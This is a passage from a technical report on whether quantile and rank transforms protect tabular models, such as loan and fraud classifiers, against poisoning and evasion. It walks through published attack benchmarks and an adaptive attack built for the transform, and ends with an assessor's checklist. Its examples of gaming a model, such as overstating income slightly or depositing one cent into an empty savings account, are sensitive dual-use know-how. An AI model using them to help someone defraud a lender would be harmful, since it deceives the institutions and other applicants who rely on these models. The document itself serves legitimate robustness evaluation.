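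The attacker must also be able to rewrite every row in both sets, which is more access than most of the attackers described so far have. Someone with that much control could do simpler damage, such as swapping values between customers. A defender can look for both attacks by comparing the rank correlations between columns in each new snapshot with those in the frozen reference. This check would catch the change in the example, where two columns that used to rise together now move in opposite directions. It would probably miss a handful of swapped incomes in a table of 2,000 rows, because they would barely change the correlations.

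## Testing against changes that move a row past its neighbours

Few outsiders have the access needed to rewrite whole columns. An applicant or a fraudster usually controls one row, and the simplest attack is to change a value by a plausible amount so that it passes other people's values. Someone who reports an income of 33,000 instead of 30,000 stays well inside the normal range, so the cap on extreme values has no effect and a range alarm does not go off. But the new income ranks higher, and the transform passes that change to the model.

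### How far a small change moves the input

As noted earlier, raising a value raises its quantile by the share of reference values it passes. For a small increase d from x and a large reference set, this is approximately

change in F = f(x) × d,

where f is the column's density, meaning the share of rows per unit of raw value near x. The same raw change therefore counts for more where rows are crowded and for less where they are sparse.

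Suppose incomes follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed) with a median of 30,000 and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The density at income x is φ(z)/(0.8x), where z = ln(x/30,000)/0.8 and φ is the standard normal density. At the median this is 0.399/24,000, or about 0.0000166, so an extra 1,000 raises the cumulative distribution function F by about 0.0166. In a reference set of 2,000 rows, an applicant with the median income would pass about 33 others by adding 1,000.

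The table gives each change in standard deviations of the transformed column, so that the results can be compared with ordinary standardisation. That standard deviation is 0.289 for uniform output and 1 for normal output. The raw incomes have a standard deviation of about 39,100.

| Income before adding 1,000 | Reference rows passed, out of 2,000 | Standardised | Quantile, uniform output | Quantile, normal output |
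|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39 | 0.026 | 0.067 | 0.125 |
| 16,000 | 46 | 0.026 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| 30,000 | 33 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| 60,000 | 11 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 200,000 | 0.3 | 0.026 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |

Compared with standardisation, the transform with uniform output magnifies small changes for incomes between about 4,800 and 53,000, a range that covers three quarters of the applicants. The effect peaks near 16,000, where overstating income by 1,000 moves the input three times as far as it would after standardisation. At 200,000, the same overstatement moves the input only a fiftieth as far. The transform is therefore less resistant to small lies from ordinary applicants, which are also the hardest to notice, and more resistant to those from the rich.

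A larger change in the input doesn't always produce a larger change in the prediction. A linear model trained on the transformed column may learn a smaller weight for it. A nearest-neighbour model has no such weight to adjust, so the full magnification carries into its distances. With a decision tree retrained on the transformed values, an applicant needs almost exactly the same extra income to cross a threshold as before.

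An attacker can also spread the change over many columns. In a linear model with 20 columns and weights of up to 2, as in the earlier poisoning example, shifting every transformed value by 0.02 in the attacker's favour can change the score by up to 0.8. That is four times the most that replacing 10 of 2,000 reference rows could change it. In a column like the incomes above, a shift of 0.02 at the median requires changing the income by about 1,200.

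### One cent in a mostly-zero column

The formula assumes a smooth density, which columns with many tied values don't have. Suppose 70% of a bank's applicants have nothing in their savings account. Under average ranks, every zero maps to 0.35, halfway between 0 and 0.70. An applicant who deposits one cent has more savings than 70% of the reference applicants and maps to 0.70, a move of 1.5 standard deviations of the transformed column. If the column were standardised instead, one cent would barely change the value, so the rank transform creates this weakness.

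The size of the jump depends on the counting rule. Scikit-learn's uniform output maps a column's minimum to 0, so raising a zero to one cent moves the output by about 0.70. The exact count F already maps a zero to 0.70, and raising the zero to one cent leaves the output there. The exact count therefore removes this jump for a column that cannot go negative.

The exact count moves the large jump to just below the maximum when the ties are at the top of a column. If 40% of customers have the maximum score of 100, it gives them a rank of 1 but gives a customer with 99.9 only 0.60. Ties in the middle of a column cause smaller jumps. If a fifth of all payments are for exactly 50 euros, payments of 49.99 and 50.01 are 0.20 apart under any of these rules for ties.

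A defender can make such jumps harder to produce by rounding raw values to a meaningful unit before fitting and applying the transform. If savings are rounded to the nearest 100 euros, the applicant needs at least 50 euros to rank above the applicants recorded at zero. Rounding loses some detail, and it does not help with counts, where the smallest step (one previous loan instead of none) may be easy to fake.

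### What evasion attacks achieve on current models

No published benchmark seems to have placed a quantile transform in front of a model and then attacked single rows within their normal range. The closest evidence comes from attacks on models without the transform. The strongest is the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), from 2024. It first follows the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input increase the model's error fastest. It then runs a genetic search, which repeatedly alters candidate rows and keeps the most promising ones. This search needs only the model's predicted probabilities. Both stages apply the rules of the domain, such as the rule that a web address can't be shorter than the host name inside it.

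In the same year, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used CAA in *TabularBench* to test more than 200 neural networks, with seven defences adapted from computer vision, in five scenarios from finance, healthcare and security. The benchmark did not cover tabular foundation models, but in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, giving the models up to 10,000 context rows.

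Djilani and colleagues' three main datasets cover loans, phishing addresses and survival in intensive care. The attacker knows the model and its context but can change only the query row. For the loan data, they fix 19 columns, because the lender controls them, and keep every other column between the smallest and largest values in the training set. A quantile transform caps only values outside that range, so the cap would not have changed any values here.

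The table shows the percentage of positive rows, such as loans that went unpaid, that each model still recognised:

| Model | Dataset | No attack | Gradient only | Gradient, then search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Loans | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | Phishing | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | Intensive care | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | Loans | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| TabICL | Phishing | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
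| TabICL | Intensive care | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | Loans | 67.9 | – | 10.3 |
| XGBoost | Phishing | 97.4 | – | 16.3 |
| XGBoost | Intensive care | 80.4 | – | 35.7 |

The most robust model without special training was STG, a neural network that learns which columns to ignore. It still identified 52.6% of the unpaid loans under the full attack. On a fourth dataset, about homeowners' credit, TabPFNv2 fell from 73.5% to 0.3%.

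XGBoost's results are the most informative about rank transforms, because its trees use almost nothing but the order of the values in each column, which is all that a rank transform keeps. A quantile transform in front of XGBoost would therefore hardly change its predictions, and an attacker who searched over the same raw values should do about as well. Djilani and colleagues did not test that combination, so this is an inference, but it is a good reason to doubt that discarding scale alone protects a model against changes within the normal range.

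The effect on TabPFNv2 and TabICL is harder to predict, because these models do respond to gaps between values. Magnification could make them easier to evade in crowded parts of a column and harder in the tails. Djilani and colleagues also simplified the models' preprocessing by running one estimator instead of the usual four, to control the attack better. They found no significant change in accuracy without an attack. Estimators can prepare the same table in different ways, so all four together might be somewhat harder to attack. Djilani and colleagues do not say whether the gradients passed through the models' own preprocessing or started after it.

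An attacker could also reach lower figures than those in the table, which uses 100 search iterations. On the phishing data, increasing the iterations from 50 to 200 more than halved the accuracy of both foundation models. Doubling the permitted distance made little difference except on the intensive-care data.

*TabAttackBench* tests more tables, but against weaker attackers. It runs five gradient attacks on logistic regression and three neural networks, two of them transformers, across 11 datasets. Logistic regression was generally the easiest to mislead on the numeric tables. The transformers usually needed larger changes. On one dataset of software defects, the attacks had almost no effect until the permitted change passed a certain size, then succeeded almost every time, so a test at one small size could have missed the weakness.

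Several of these attacks would be easy to spot. On census data, almost all the rows produced by three of the five attacks were outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a row lies from the rest, accounting for correlations between columns. The other two attacks produced outliers in 14% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. A row can combine ordinary values in an unusual way, so checking whole rows would catch some evasion that per-column range alarms miss.

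### Budgets that flatter the transform

He and colleagues rescale every numeric column to run from 0 to 1 and state attack budgets on that scale. For three of the attacks, success levelled off most often at a budget of 0.3. Reusing that number to test a quantile transform would give badly misleading results.

Suppose the log-normal incomes in a training table run from 1,000 to 601,000. After min–max scaling, a change of 0.3 corresponds to 180,000, which lifts the median applicant from 30,000 to 210,000, above 99% of the others. After a quantile transform, the same change lifts that applicant from the 50th to the 80th percentile, an income of about 58,800 and an increase of 28,800. The attacker of the defended model can therefore overstate the applicant's income by less than a sixth as much, so that model would probably look more robust even if the transform gave it no protection.

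In the tail, the bias is reversed. A budget of 0.01 allows a raw change of 6,000 after min–max scaling, wherever the applicant starts, but after the quantile transform it allows a change of about 37,800 for an applicant moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile. A fair comparison therefore has to give the attacker the same raw changes in both cases.

### Binning, the closest tested relative

Researchers have tested equal-frequency binning, a form of discretisation that is in effect a quantile transform with only a few steps.

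Zhou, Zaidi and colleagues (2022) proposed two defences based on binning in *Discretization Inspired Defence Algorithm Against Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. D2A3 trains a neural network on the bins and adds attacked rows to the training data. D2A3N keeps the inputs as ordinary numbers but treats any value very close to a bin boundary as suspicious and replaces it with the median of its bin. The paper describes the result as a state-of-the-art defence for tabular data. An attacker who knows the second rule could evade it by moving a value well past the boundary. If the boundary is 50 and values from 49 to 51 are treated as suspicious, a value moved from 48 to 52 changes bins without being replaced.

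In *Improving neural network's robustness on tabular data with D-layers*, Xia, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) moved the binning inside the network. Their D1 layer learns its boundaries during training. Their D2 layer sorts each batch of rows into five equal-sized groups per column, during both training and use, and is the closest published method to a quantile transform. They compared both layers with a plain network, with D2A3N (without its attacked training rows), and with Madry's adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked rows. The tests covered 24 public datasets with 1,000 to 581,012 rows each.

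All three attacks use gradients. FGSM takes one step in the direction that increases the error. DeepFool repeatedly aims for the nearest point where the prediction changes. LowProFool does something similar but prefers to change less important columns. The table gives average accuracy under each:

| Defence | FGSM | LowProFool | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
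| D2A3N | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| D1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| D2 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The plain network's average accuracy without an attack was 0.89. D2 therefore recovered 28 to 40 points of what the attacks had cost. (The paper's text credits D2 with gains of 34 to 48 points, but those are D1's.)

Some of the robust accuracy may be meaningless. D1 scored the same 0.96 under all three attacks on a thyroid dataset called sick, and the same 0.89 under all three on a dataset about people's movements. Both scores are higher than the plain network's accuracy without an attack. A network that gave nearly every row the same label could produce this pattern, since attacks can't change the output of a model that ignores its input. The results table does not list D1's and D2's accuracy without an attack, which would help to check this.

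Using ranks also seems to matter less than binning the inputs. Xia and colleagues tried D2 with equal-width bins, which depend on raw values rather than ranks. Accuracy under FGSM was 0.65, the same as with bins holding equal numbers of rows. Under LowProFool and DeepFool, it was 7 points lower than with equal-count bins. Ranks may explain that difference, but either kind of bin gave most of the gain over the plain network.

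They also tested a one-sided distortion, changing every test value x to x⁵ + x + 300 while leaving the training data alone. D2 averaged 0.89 and the plain network 0.60. In principle D2 should do well here because it ranks each test batch internally, though this has the drawbacks described earlier. But the figures look unreliable, because D2's accuracy is 0.89 on 17 of the 24 datasets, including a German credit dataset where the plain network scored only 0.71 on undistorted data.

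None of the reported attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Xia and colleagues count it as a strength of D2 that gradient attacks on the original input "will not be effective", because its binning step is not differentiable. They do not explain how their own attacks obtained a gradient through D2. The test of D1 may have been somewhat fairer. During training, D1 copies the gradient from the binned value straight to the original number, and an adaptive attacker would use a similar method. If the attacks used those copied gradients, they had an approximate direction in which to change the input.

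### Why steps can defeat a gradient without protecting the model

Suppose the reference values are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a lender approves anyone whose transformed income is at least 0.8. An applicant earning 45 has F = 0.6. F is flat between 40 and 50, so its slope at 45 is zero. FGSM uses the slope to choose which way to move a row, so it leaves this one unchanged. A tester who ran only FGSM would report that the attack had failed, even though the applicant could get the loan by reporting an income of 50.

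Coarser steps make the gradient even less informative without making evasion harder on average. With five equal-sized bins, a column has four internal boundaries. If an attacker can raise F by 0.02, only about 8% of rows are close enough to a boundary to cross it, but those rows jump a whole bin. In a table with 20 independent columns, about 81% of rows have at least one column that close to a boundary. The attacker can find it by trying each column in turn, which takes at most 20 attempts.

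This problem first arose in research on images. In 2017, *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, by Guo, Rana and colleagues, proposed altering pictures before classifying them, for example by storing fewer colour levels. It argued that its best defences were strong partly because they were not differentiable. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined this defence and eight others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One of their methods ran the real defence forwards but treated the non-differentiable step as a smooth function when calculating the gradient. They found that seven of the nine defences relied on unusable gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the broken defences was thermometer encoding, which turns a number into a row of ordered bins.

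The results of Djilani and colleagues show several signs of the same problem in tabular data. On the phishing data, TabICL recognised 82.9% of the positive rows under the gradient attack but only 20.2% once the search ran as well. The gradient attack alone would have made TabICL look far more robust than TabPFNv2, which recognised 47.6% under that attack and 25.2% with the search added.

Training a defence against a gradient attack can add to a false impression of robustness. One defence replaces rows in the context with attacked versions that keep their correct labels, so that the model can learn from them. When these rows were built with the gradient attack, TabPFNv2's score on the phishing data rose from 47.6% to 94.7% against that attack. Against the full attack it was 25.9%, practically the same as the 25.2% without the defence. Building the rows with the full attack raised the score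 against the full attack to 69.4%.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is a step function like F. Gradient attacks cannot run on it, so CAA has to rely on its search. On the loan data, the forest still recognised 27.5% of positive rows when CAA attacked it directly. When Djilani and colleagues instead gave it rows they had built to mislead VIME, a neural network with usable gradients, it recognised only 6.5%, so the search had missed changes that would have worked.

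How well a transfer attack like this one works depends heavily on the choice of the first model, so testing with only one is not enough. The rows built against VIME also reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9% on the loan data, about as low as a direct attack, but left it at 90.0% on the phishing data. Rows built against another network, RLN, reduced TabICL to 17.5% on the phishing data, below the 20.2% of the direct attack.

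### An attack built for the quantile transform

A quantile transform is easier to attack than most image defences, because each column has its own increasing function and the attacker can read that function backwards. An adaptive attack has three steps:

1. Transform the row and run an ordinary gradient attack on the transformed values, letting each one vary between 0 and 1.
2. For each changed value, look up the cheapest raw value that reaches the new quantile. In the five-value column, a target of 0.75 requires a raw value of 50, which gives 0.8.
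3. Check the new row against the domain's rules and the attacker's budget, then send it through the complete pipeline and count it only if the final prediction changes.

The first step avoids the flat parts of F entirely. It also suits the usual software, because scikit-learn's transform runs outside the libraries that calculate gradients for neural networks, so a standard attack normally begins at the transformed values. But the first step is not enough on its own. Changes from 0.50 to 0.51 and from 0.98 to 0.99 are the same size after the transform, but in the income example the first requires raising income by about 600 and the second by about 37,800. The attack should therefore penalise changes to each column as it searches, with a penalty that depends on the row's starting value.

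Some quantiles don't correspond to any possible raw value. For example, the number of previous loans has to be a whole number, and a column with 70% zeros has no values between zero and the smallest positive amount. Rounding the result of a gradient attack to the nearest possible value can undo the attack, so it helps to run a short search around the rounded row afterwards.

Hiding the stored quantiles would probably not slow an attacker down by much, because anyone with 2,000 rows from the same population can estimate F closely. Djilani and colleagues tested a related case by building attacks on a copy of TabPFNv2 with different context rows from the same source. On the intensive-care data, these attacks reduced the real model's score to 35.4%, compared with 30.8% when the attacker had the exact context. The difference was much larger on the loan data, 32.6% compared with 9.2%. Secrecy can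 make an attack harder on some tables, but a defender can't easily know in advance which ones.

### An evaluation checklist

An assessor who has to judge an installed transform can ask for the following:

- A list of the columns that the attacker can change, with the direction, the limits and the cost of each change. For card fraud, the limits that Melo and colleagues collected from domain experts are a reasonable start. In a column spread out like the incomes above, their maximum increase, a factor of five, takes the median to the 98th percentile.

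- Every budget in both raw cost and percentiles. An extra 3,000 moves an applicant from the 50th to the 55th percentile at an income of 30,000, but by only half a percentile at 100,000.

- Results at several budgets, from zero up to one that allows any value in the column's range. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so success should never fall as the budget grows. He and colleagues saw it fall for one transformer on a breast-cancer dataset and suggest misleading gradients as a possible reason. If many predictions survive even the largest budget, either the fixed columns decide them or the attack is too weak.

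- At least two gradient attacks. One should work on the transformed values and map them back, as above. The other should start from raw values and use a smooth curve in place of F when calculating the gradient.

- A gradient-free search on the complete pipeline, repeated with twice as many iterations until accuracy stops falling. For the foundation models, a full run of CAA took Djilani and colleagues about one hour on a graphics processor on average, and the search accounted for more than 90% of the computing resources. That is affordable for most organisations that would run such a model.

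- Transfer from several other models, including a neural network and the same model trained without the transform. The second is cheap to obtain and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

- The smallest possible change at every heavily tied value, for example one cent added to a zero balance or one point taken off a maximum score. General attacks can miss these jumps because the slope on either side of them gives no warning.

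- One combined score, which counts a row as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds on it. With 1,000 attacked rows and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

- The same model without the transform as a control, retrained on ordinary standardised columns and attacked with the same rows, raw budgets and search effort. If the defended model does better only against gradient attacks, the transform has mostly hidden the gradient. If it also does better against the search and the transferred rows, it has made evasion more expensive, and the assessor can weigh that gain against any accuracy lost on unattacked data.

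## Measuring the information and accuracy lost

How much accuracy the transform costs on unattacked data depends on what information it removes and whether the model was using it. Five kinds of information disappear from the transformed columns:

- Gaps between values. Incomes of 20, 21 and 60 become 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so 21 now lies midway between the other two.
- The distance of an extreme value from the rest. If the second-largest of 2,000 card payments is €900, the largest maps to 1 whether it is €901 or €90,000.
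- Comparisons and ratios between columns in the same unit. Blood pressure readings of 130 and 85 differ by 45, which doctors use as a measurement in its own right. Quantiles of 0.6 and 0.7 for the same patient don't reveal that difference.
- Straight-line relations. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, every extra unit of electricity adds the same amount to a bill. Plotted against the quantile of consumption, the bill rises slowly where households are crowded and steeply among the heaviest users.
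- Extrapolation. If the largest flat in the reference rows measures 200 square metres, a flat of 250 gets the same input, and a linear price model adds nothing for the extra 50.

Some of this loss is recoverable. With a frozen reference, F is a fixed function, and a neural network with enough labelled rows can learn to roughly undo it. The network could then predict the electricity bill well, although it would need more rows than a linear model trained on raw consumption. Training can't teach the network to distinguish the flat of 250 square metres from the flat of 200, because their inputs are identical.

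Decision trees lose little from the transform because they depend almost entirely on the order of input values. Beyond their last threshold, they predict a constant with or without it.

### A rule that compares two columns

Suppose a lender wants to flag applicants whose debt exceeds their income. A linear model can express this rule exactly in raw units as debt − income > 0.

After the transform, let u be an applicant's income quantile and v the debt quantile. The same rule becomes

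v > F_debt(F_income⁻¹(u)).

To apply it, the model has to convert u back into euros using the distribution of incomes, then look up that amount in the distribution of debts. The table shows this calculation for the log-normal incomes used earlier (median 30,000, log standard deviation 0.8) and log-normal debts (median 10,000, log standard deviation 1.2).

| Income quantile | Income | Debt quantile at which debt equals income |
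|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10,800 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 17,500 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 30,000 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 51,500 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 83,600 | 0.96 |

The boundary is now a curve. A linear model that drew a straight line through the first and last rows of the table would put the limit for a median earner at a debt quantile of 0.74, or about 21,900, so it would wrongly flag people who earn 30,000 and owe 25,000. Normal output straightens this boundary because both columns are log-normal, but the boundary would stay curved for most other pairs of distributions.

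The curve also moves when either distribution changes. If debts double and the defender refits the transform, the limit for a median earner falls from 0.82 to 0.63. A model that keeps its old boundary would then miss many applicants who owe more than they earn.

Any per-column transform that cancels changes of scale also loses the comparison between debt and income. For example, multiplying every debt by ten raises many debts above the matching incomes but leaves the ranks in both columns unchanged.

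### What statistical tests lose by using ranks

Statisticians have long measured how much information a hypothesis test loses by using ranks instead of the original values. The t-test compares the means of two groups, while the Wilcoxon test uses ranks to test whether the values in one group tend to be higher. The relative efficiency of two tests is the ratio of the sample sizes they need to detect the same small difference equally often. An efficiency of 0.5 for the Wilcoxon test would mean it needs twice as many rows as the t-test.

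If the two groups have the same distribution except that one lies further to the right, the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test in large samples is

12σ² × (∫ f(x)² dx)²,

where f is the density and σ its standard deviation. For a normal distribution this is 3/π, or about 0.955, so the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more rows. Hodges and Lehmann proved in 1956 that it never falls below 0.864 for such shifts, and a density shaped like a parabola reaches that minimum. Two years later, Chernoff and Savage showed that a test on normal scores, which are ranks mapped to a normal distribution, never has an efficiency below 1.

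Ranks can also do much better than raw values. Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013) note in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* that the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test can be arbitrarily large. The Wilcoxon test can also be up to 6/π (about 1.91) times as efficient as a test based on normal scores, so normal scores are not always the better choice.

The worst-case loss of 14% of the data applies to tests that only have to detect a shift in one column, and the order of the values is enough for that. A model may need the size of a value or its relation to another column, so it may lose more than 14% under a quantile transform.

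A simple case shows how far the two problems can differ. Suppose the target is exactly proportional to one column, so that a linear regression on the raw column explains all of the target's variance. The table gives the share of variance that the regression explains after the transform, next to the Wilcoxon test's efficiency for a shift in the same column.

| Distribution of the column | Wilcoxon efficiency | Variance explained, uniform output | Variance explained, normal output |
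|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Normal | 0.955 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Log-normal incomes, as above | 3.5 | 61% | 71% |

For the incomes, the rank test needs less than a third as many rows as the t-test, yet a linear regression on the quantiles leaves 39% of the variance unexplained. Collecting more rows makes up for an inefficient test but not for this error, which arises because the outcome isn't linear in the quantiles.

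The result reverses if the target depends on the logarithm of income. The raw column then explains only 71% of the variance, while the uniform output explains 95.5% and the normal output explains all of it. Whether the transform raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on the table and has to be measured.

### Networks trained on transformed inputs

The most recent large comparison is by Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation*. They trained five kinds of neural network on 38 datasets, 26 for classification and 12 for regression, with nine ways of preparing the numeric columns. For every combination, they ran 100 tuning trials so that each network could adapt to its inputs, then trained the chosen configuration with 15 random seeds.

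The table shows average classification accuracy for four of the nine methods. "Equal-count stretch" divides a column into bins with equal numbers of rows, rescales the bins to the same width, and interpolates within each one. This amounts to a uniform quantile transform with few stored quantiles. "Robust scaling and smooth clipping" is an intermediate option described below.

| Network | Standardisation | Quantile, normal output | Equal-count stretch | Robust scaling and smooth clipping |
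|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 81.6% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Plain network | 81.9% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| MLP-PLR | 82.1% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| RealMLP | 83.3% | 83.7% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| ResNet | 81.9% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 82.5% |

The quantile transform raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points for three networks compared with standardisation, and lowered it by 0.3 points for two. These averages exclude cases where the choice of method made no difference beyond random variation between seeds, so the typical effect is smaller. In regression, the share of variance explained rose by up to 2.8 points for one network and fell by up to 1.6 points for another.

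The normal-output quantile transform does less well on a second measure, for which Ye and colleagues rescale the results on each dataset so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. Standardisation scored higher than the transform for every network except FT-Transformer. For MLP-PLR and RealMLP, the quantile transform had the higher average accuracy but the lower score, which suggests that it lost slightly on many datasets and gained more on a few.

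The equal-count stretch did better than the normal-output transform on the same score for four of the five networks and practically tied on the fifth. This is encouraging for a defender because uniform output also has the stronger poisoning bounds. But Ye and colleagues tuned the number of bins for each dataset, and fewer bins preserve more of the raw gaps. Some of the gain may therefore come from settings that protect less against two-sided distortions.

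Their best method overall, the supervised stretch, gives more width to parts of a column where the target changes quickly. A defender should be wary of it because the transform depends on the labels. Someone who flips labels in the training rows could also change the transformed values of correctly labelled rows.

*Better by Default* (Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart, 2024) tested preprocessing on more datasets, 71 for classification and 47 for regression, but with one main network, a simplified version of RealMLP. The table shows how much the error rose relative to the paper's preferred method, with 95% intervals.

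| Preprocessing | Classification error | Regression error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust scaling and smooth clipping | 0 | 0 |
| Standardisation | +2.1% (1.2 to 3.0) | +8.8% (3.9 to 13.9) |
| Quantile, normal output | +2.3% (1.5 to 3.2) | +6.3% (5.5 to 7.0) |

These changes are relative, so a 2.3% increase would raise a 10% error rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Compared with ordinary standardisation, the quantile transform increased error very little. The comparison also favoured robust scaling with smooth clipping, because Holzmüller and colleagues developed the network on these same datasets using that method.

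They then tried their method in other networks that normally use a variant of the quantile transform. For a plain network, the switch lowered the error on two of four benchmarks, by 1.5% and 4.3%, and raised it on the other two, by 1.6% and 0.7%. For TabR, a network that uses other training rows when it makes a prediction, the switch lowered the error by about 3% to 4% on all four. A quantile transform may reduce accuracy more in models that compare rows, but one network is weak evidence for that.

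Linear models should lose the most accuracy, since they cannot undo a nonlinear transform of a column. In *The Kernel Density Integral Transformation*, McCarter (2023) trained linear classifiers on 142 mostly small datasets. The average area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive row above a random negative one, was 0.866 with a quantile transform and 0.864 with min–max scaling. The transform apparently helped about as much on some tables as it hurt on others. It beat min–max scaling in a linear regression on Californian house prices, which McCarter attributes to skewed columns, but did worse on a table of hawk measurements with a different simple classifier.

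Current practice fits these results. *TabPack* (2026) uses a modified quantile transform by default for its neural networks and switches to standardisation, or to no scaling, on the rare datasets where the transform hurts performance. An engineer who trains a network from scratch can expect the transform's effect on accuracy to range, on average, from a gain of about one point to a loss of less than one point, but the effect on a particular table is still worth checking.

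### Pretrained models given transformed inputs

A pretrained tabular foundation model has fewer ways to adapt. Its weights are fixed, and it learned from tables prepared in a particular way.

Building the transform into a model before pretraining does not seem to handicap it. Mitra, which has a quantile front end, scored within a point of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 on undistorted tables in experiments by Biloš and colleagues. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the front end's effect on performance.

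Most defenders have to add the transform to a model that is already pretrained, and no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of doing so. The losses of 8 to 10 points under rank replacement are not a fair estimate, since XGBoost, which is not pretrained, lost almost as much.

Results for binning give a better idea of how much accuracy a rank or quantile transform might lose. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* tested equal-width and equal-count bins on 13 datasets with roughly 750 to 1,540 rows. It measured classification by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per class and averages those scores. Binning lowered the median macro-F1 by 0.9 points for TabPFN-3 and 1.0 points for TabICLv2. In regression, it raised the typical error by 6.7% and 7.4%, respectively.

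The effect of binning varied widely between datasets. In a dataset about the noise of aircraft wings, equal-count binning raised TabPFN-3's error from 1.01 to 2.10. In a classification dataset about steel, accuracy was 99.7% with or without binning. A quantile transform with many stored quantiles should usually lose less accuracy, because it doesn't merge neighbouring values as binning does. The difference still has to be measured, and the wing dataset would be a good place to start because the model evidently needs fine detail there.

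A defender should check the model's existing preprocessing before adding a rank or quantile transform. TabICL first standardises each numeric column using the labelled rows. *RoFE* (2026) proves that this step cancels any shift or positive rescaling applied equally to the labelled and query rows, so a rank transform adds no protection against a change of unit that affects both.

TabICL then clips the standardised values to between −100 and 100, which gives little protection against a planted outlier. One extreme value among n rows can lie at most √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. With 2,000 rows that is about 45, so the outlier can't reach the clipping limit, but standardisation has already squeezed the genuine values together. The later steps, a power transform and the removal of outliers, may repair some of this damage. A defender can check this by planting one value and comparing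 the predictions.

### Robust scaling with smooth clipping

Some defenders will want to keep more information than ranks do. The best-tested compromise is the method that Holzmüller and colleagues use in RealMLP. It subtracts the median, divides by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and passes the result z through

f(z) = z / √(1 + (z/3)²).

The output stays between −3 and 3. For reference values of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the median is 40 and the middle half spans 20. A value of 60 becomes 0.95, 100 becomes 2.12 and 6,000 becomes 3.00. The model can therefore distinguish a moderately large value from an extreme one and extrapolate slightly beyond the reference range, whereas uniform quantile output would map all three values to 1.

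The drawback is that two-sided distortions become a problem again. Refitting the scaler still cancels a change of unit, but not a logarithm. If someone takes logarithms of the whole column and the defender refits the scaler, the transformed value for 20 moves from −0.95 to −1.24.

A single planted outlier usually has little effect because it barely moves the percentiles. An attacker who can fill more than a quarter of the reference rows could stretch the scale without limit. With 2,000 genuine rows, that would take at least 667 planted rows.

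Mostly-zero columns are an exception. When the 25th and 75th percentiles are equal, the method divides by half the distance between the minimum and the maximum instead. Suppose 80% of a column is zero and its largest value is 60. The method maps that 60 to 1.66, but after someone plants a value of 60,000, it maps the 60 to 0.002. One row has made the column useless, as it would under min–max scaling. A defender can avoid this by computing the percentiles from the positive values alone, or by rejecting implausible values before fitting.

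### Blending min–max and quantile scaling

McCarter's kernel density integral transform replaces each reference value with a smooth bump and measures what fraction of the total bump area between the column's minimum and maximum lies below the new value. It reproduces the quantile transform when the bumps are very narrow and min–max scaling when they are very wide, and intermediate widths give results between the two.

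On his 142 datasets, the average was 0.868 with the default width and 0.869 with a width chosen by cross-validation. Both were small but statistically significant improvements over both extremes. In Holzmüller and colleagues' network, however, the same transform with normal output raised the classification error by 4.9% relative to robust scaling with smooth clipping, about twice as much as an ordinary quantile transform did.

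McCarter's default sets the width of the bumps in proportion to the column's standard deviation, which a single planted value can inflate. Neither paper was designed to test this weakness. Adding 60,000 to the column of values from 20 to 60 makes the bumps far wider than the range of the genuine values. The distance between 20 and 60 shrinks from 1 to about 0.001, almost as small as under min–max scaling. Basing the width on the spread of the middle half of the column instead would remove most of this problem.

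### Quantiles with a coarse magnitude flag

Another option is to keep the quantile and add a rough size flag as a second column. The flag might be 0 up to the 99th percentile of the reference rows, 1 from there up to ten times that value, and 2 above that. A model could then distinguish a payment slightly above the usual range from one 50 times too large.

No published test of this combination seems to exist. The closest design is in *TabPFN-3* (2026), which averages several estimators that receive differently prepared copies of the table. Some copies use quantiles, and others use standardisation or robust scaling with soft clipping. This mixture is intended to improve accuracy, and it preserves much more information about size than a three-step flag would.

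The flag reintroduces a small part of a two-sided distortion. If the 99th percentile of income is 200,000, an income of 4 million gets a flag of 2. After a base-10 logarithm, the two values are 5.3 and 6.6, so the flag drops to 1. A change of unit doesn't affect the flag, because it multiplies the threshold and the value by the same factor.

Poisoning with false labels is a greater concern. Nassiri and colleagues planted extreme rows with false labels, which uniform quantile output would place very close to the largest genuine values. A flag would separate these rows again and give the attacker a clean signal to associate with the false label. For fraud or intrusion detection, sending flagged rows to a person is probably safer than giving the flag to the model.

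### Ratios computed before ranking

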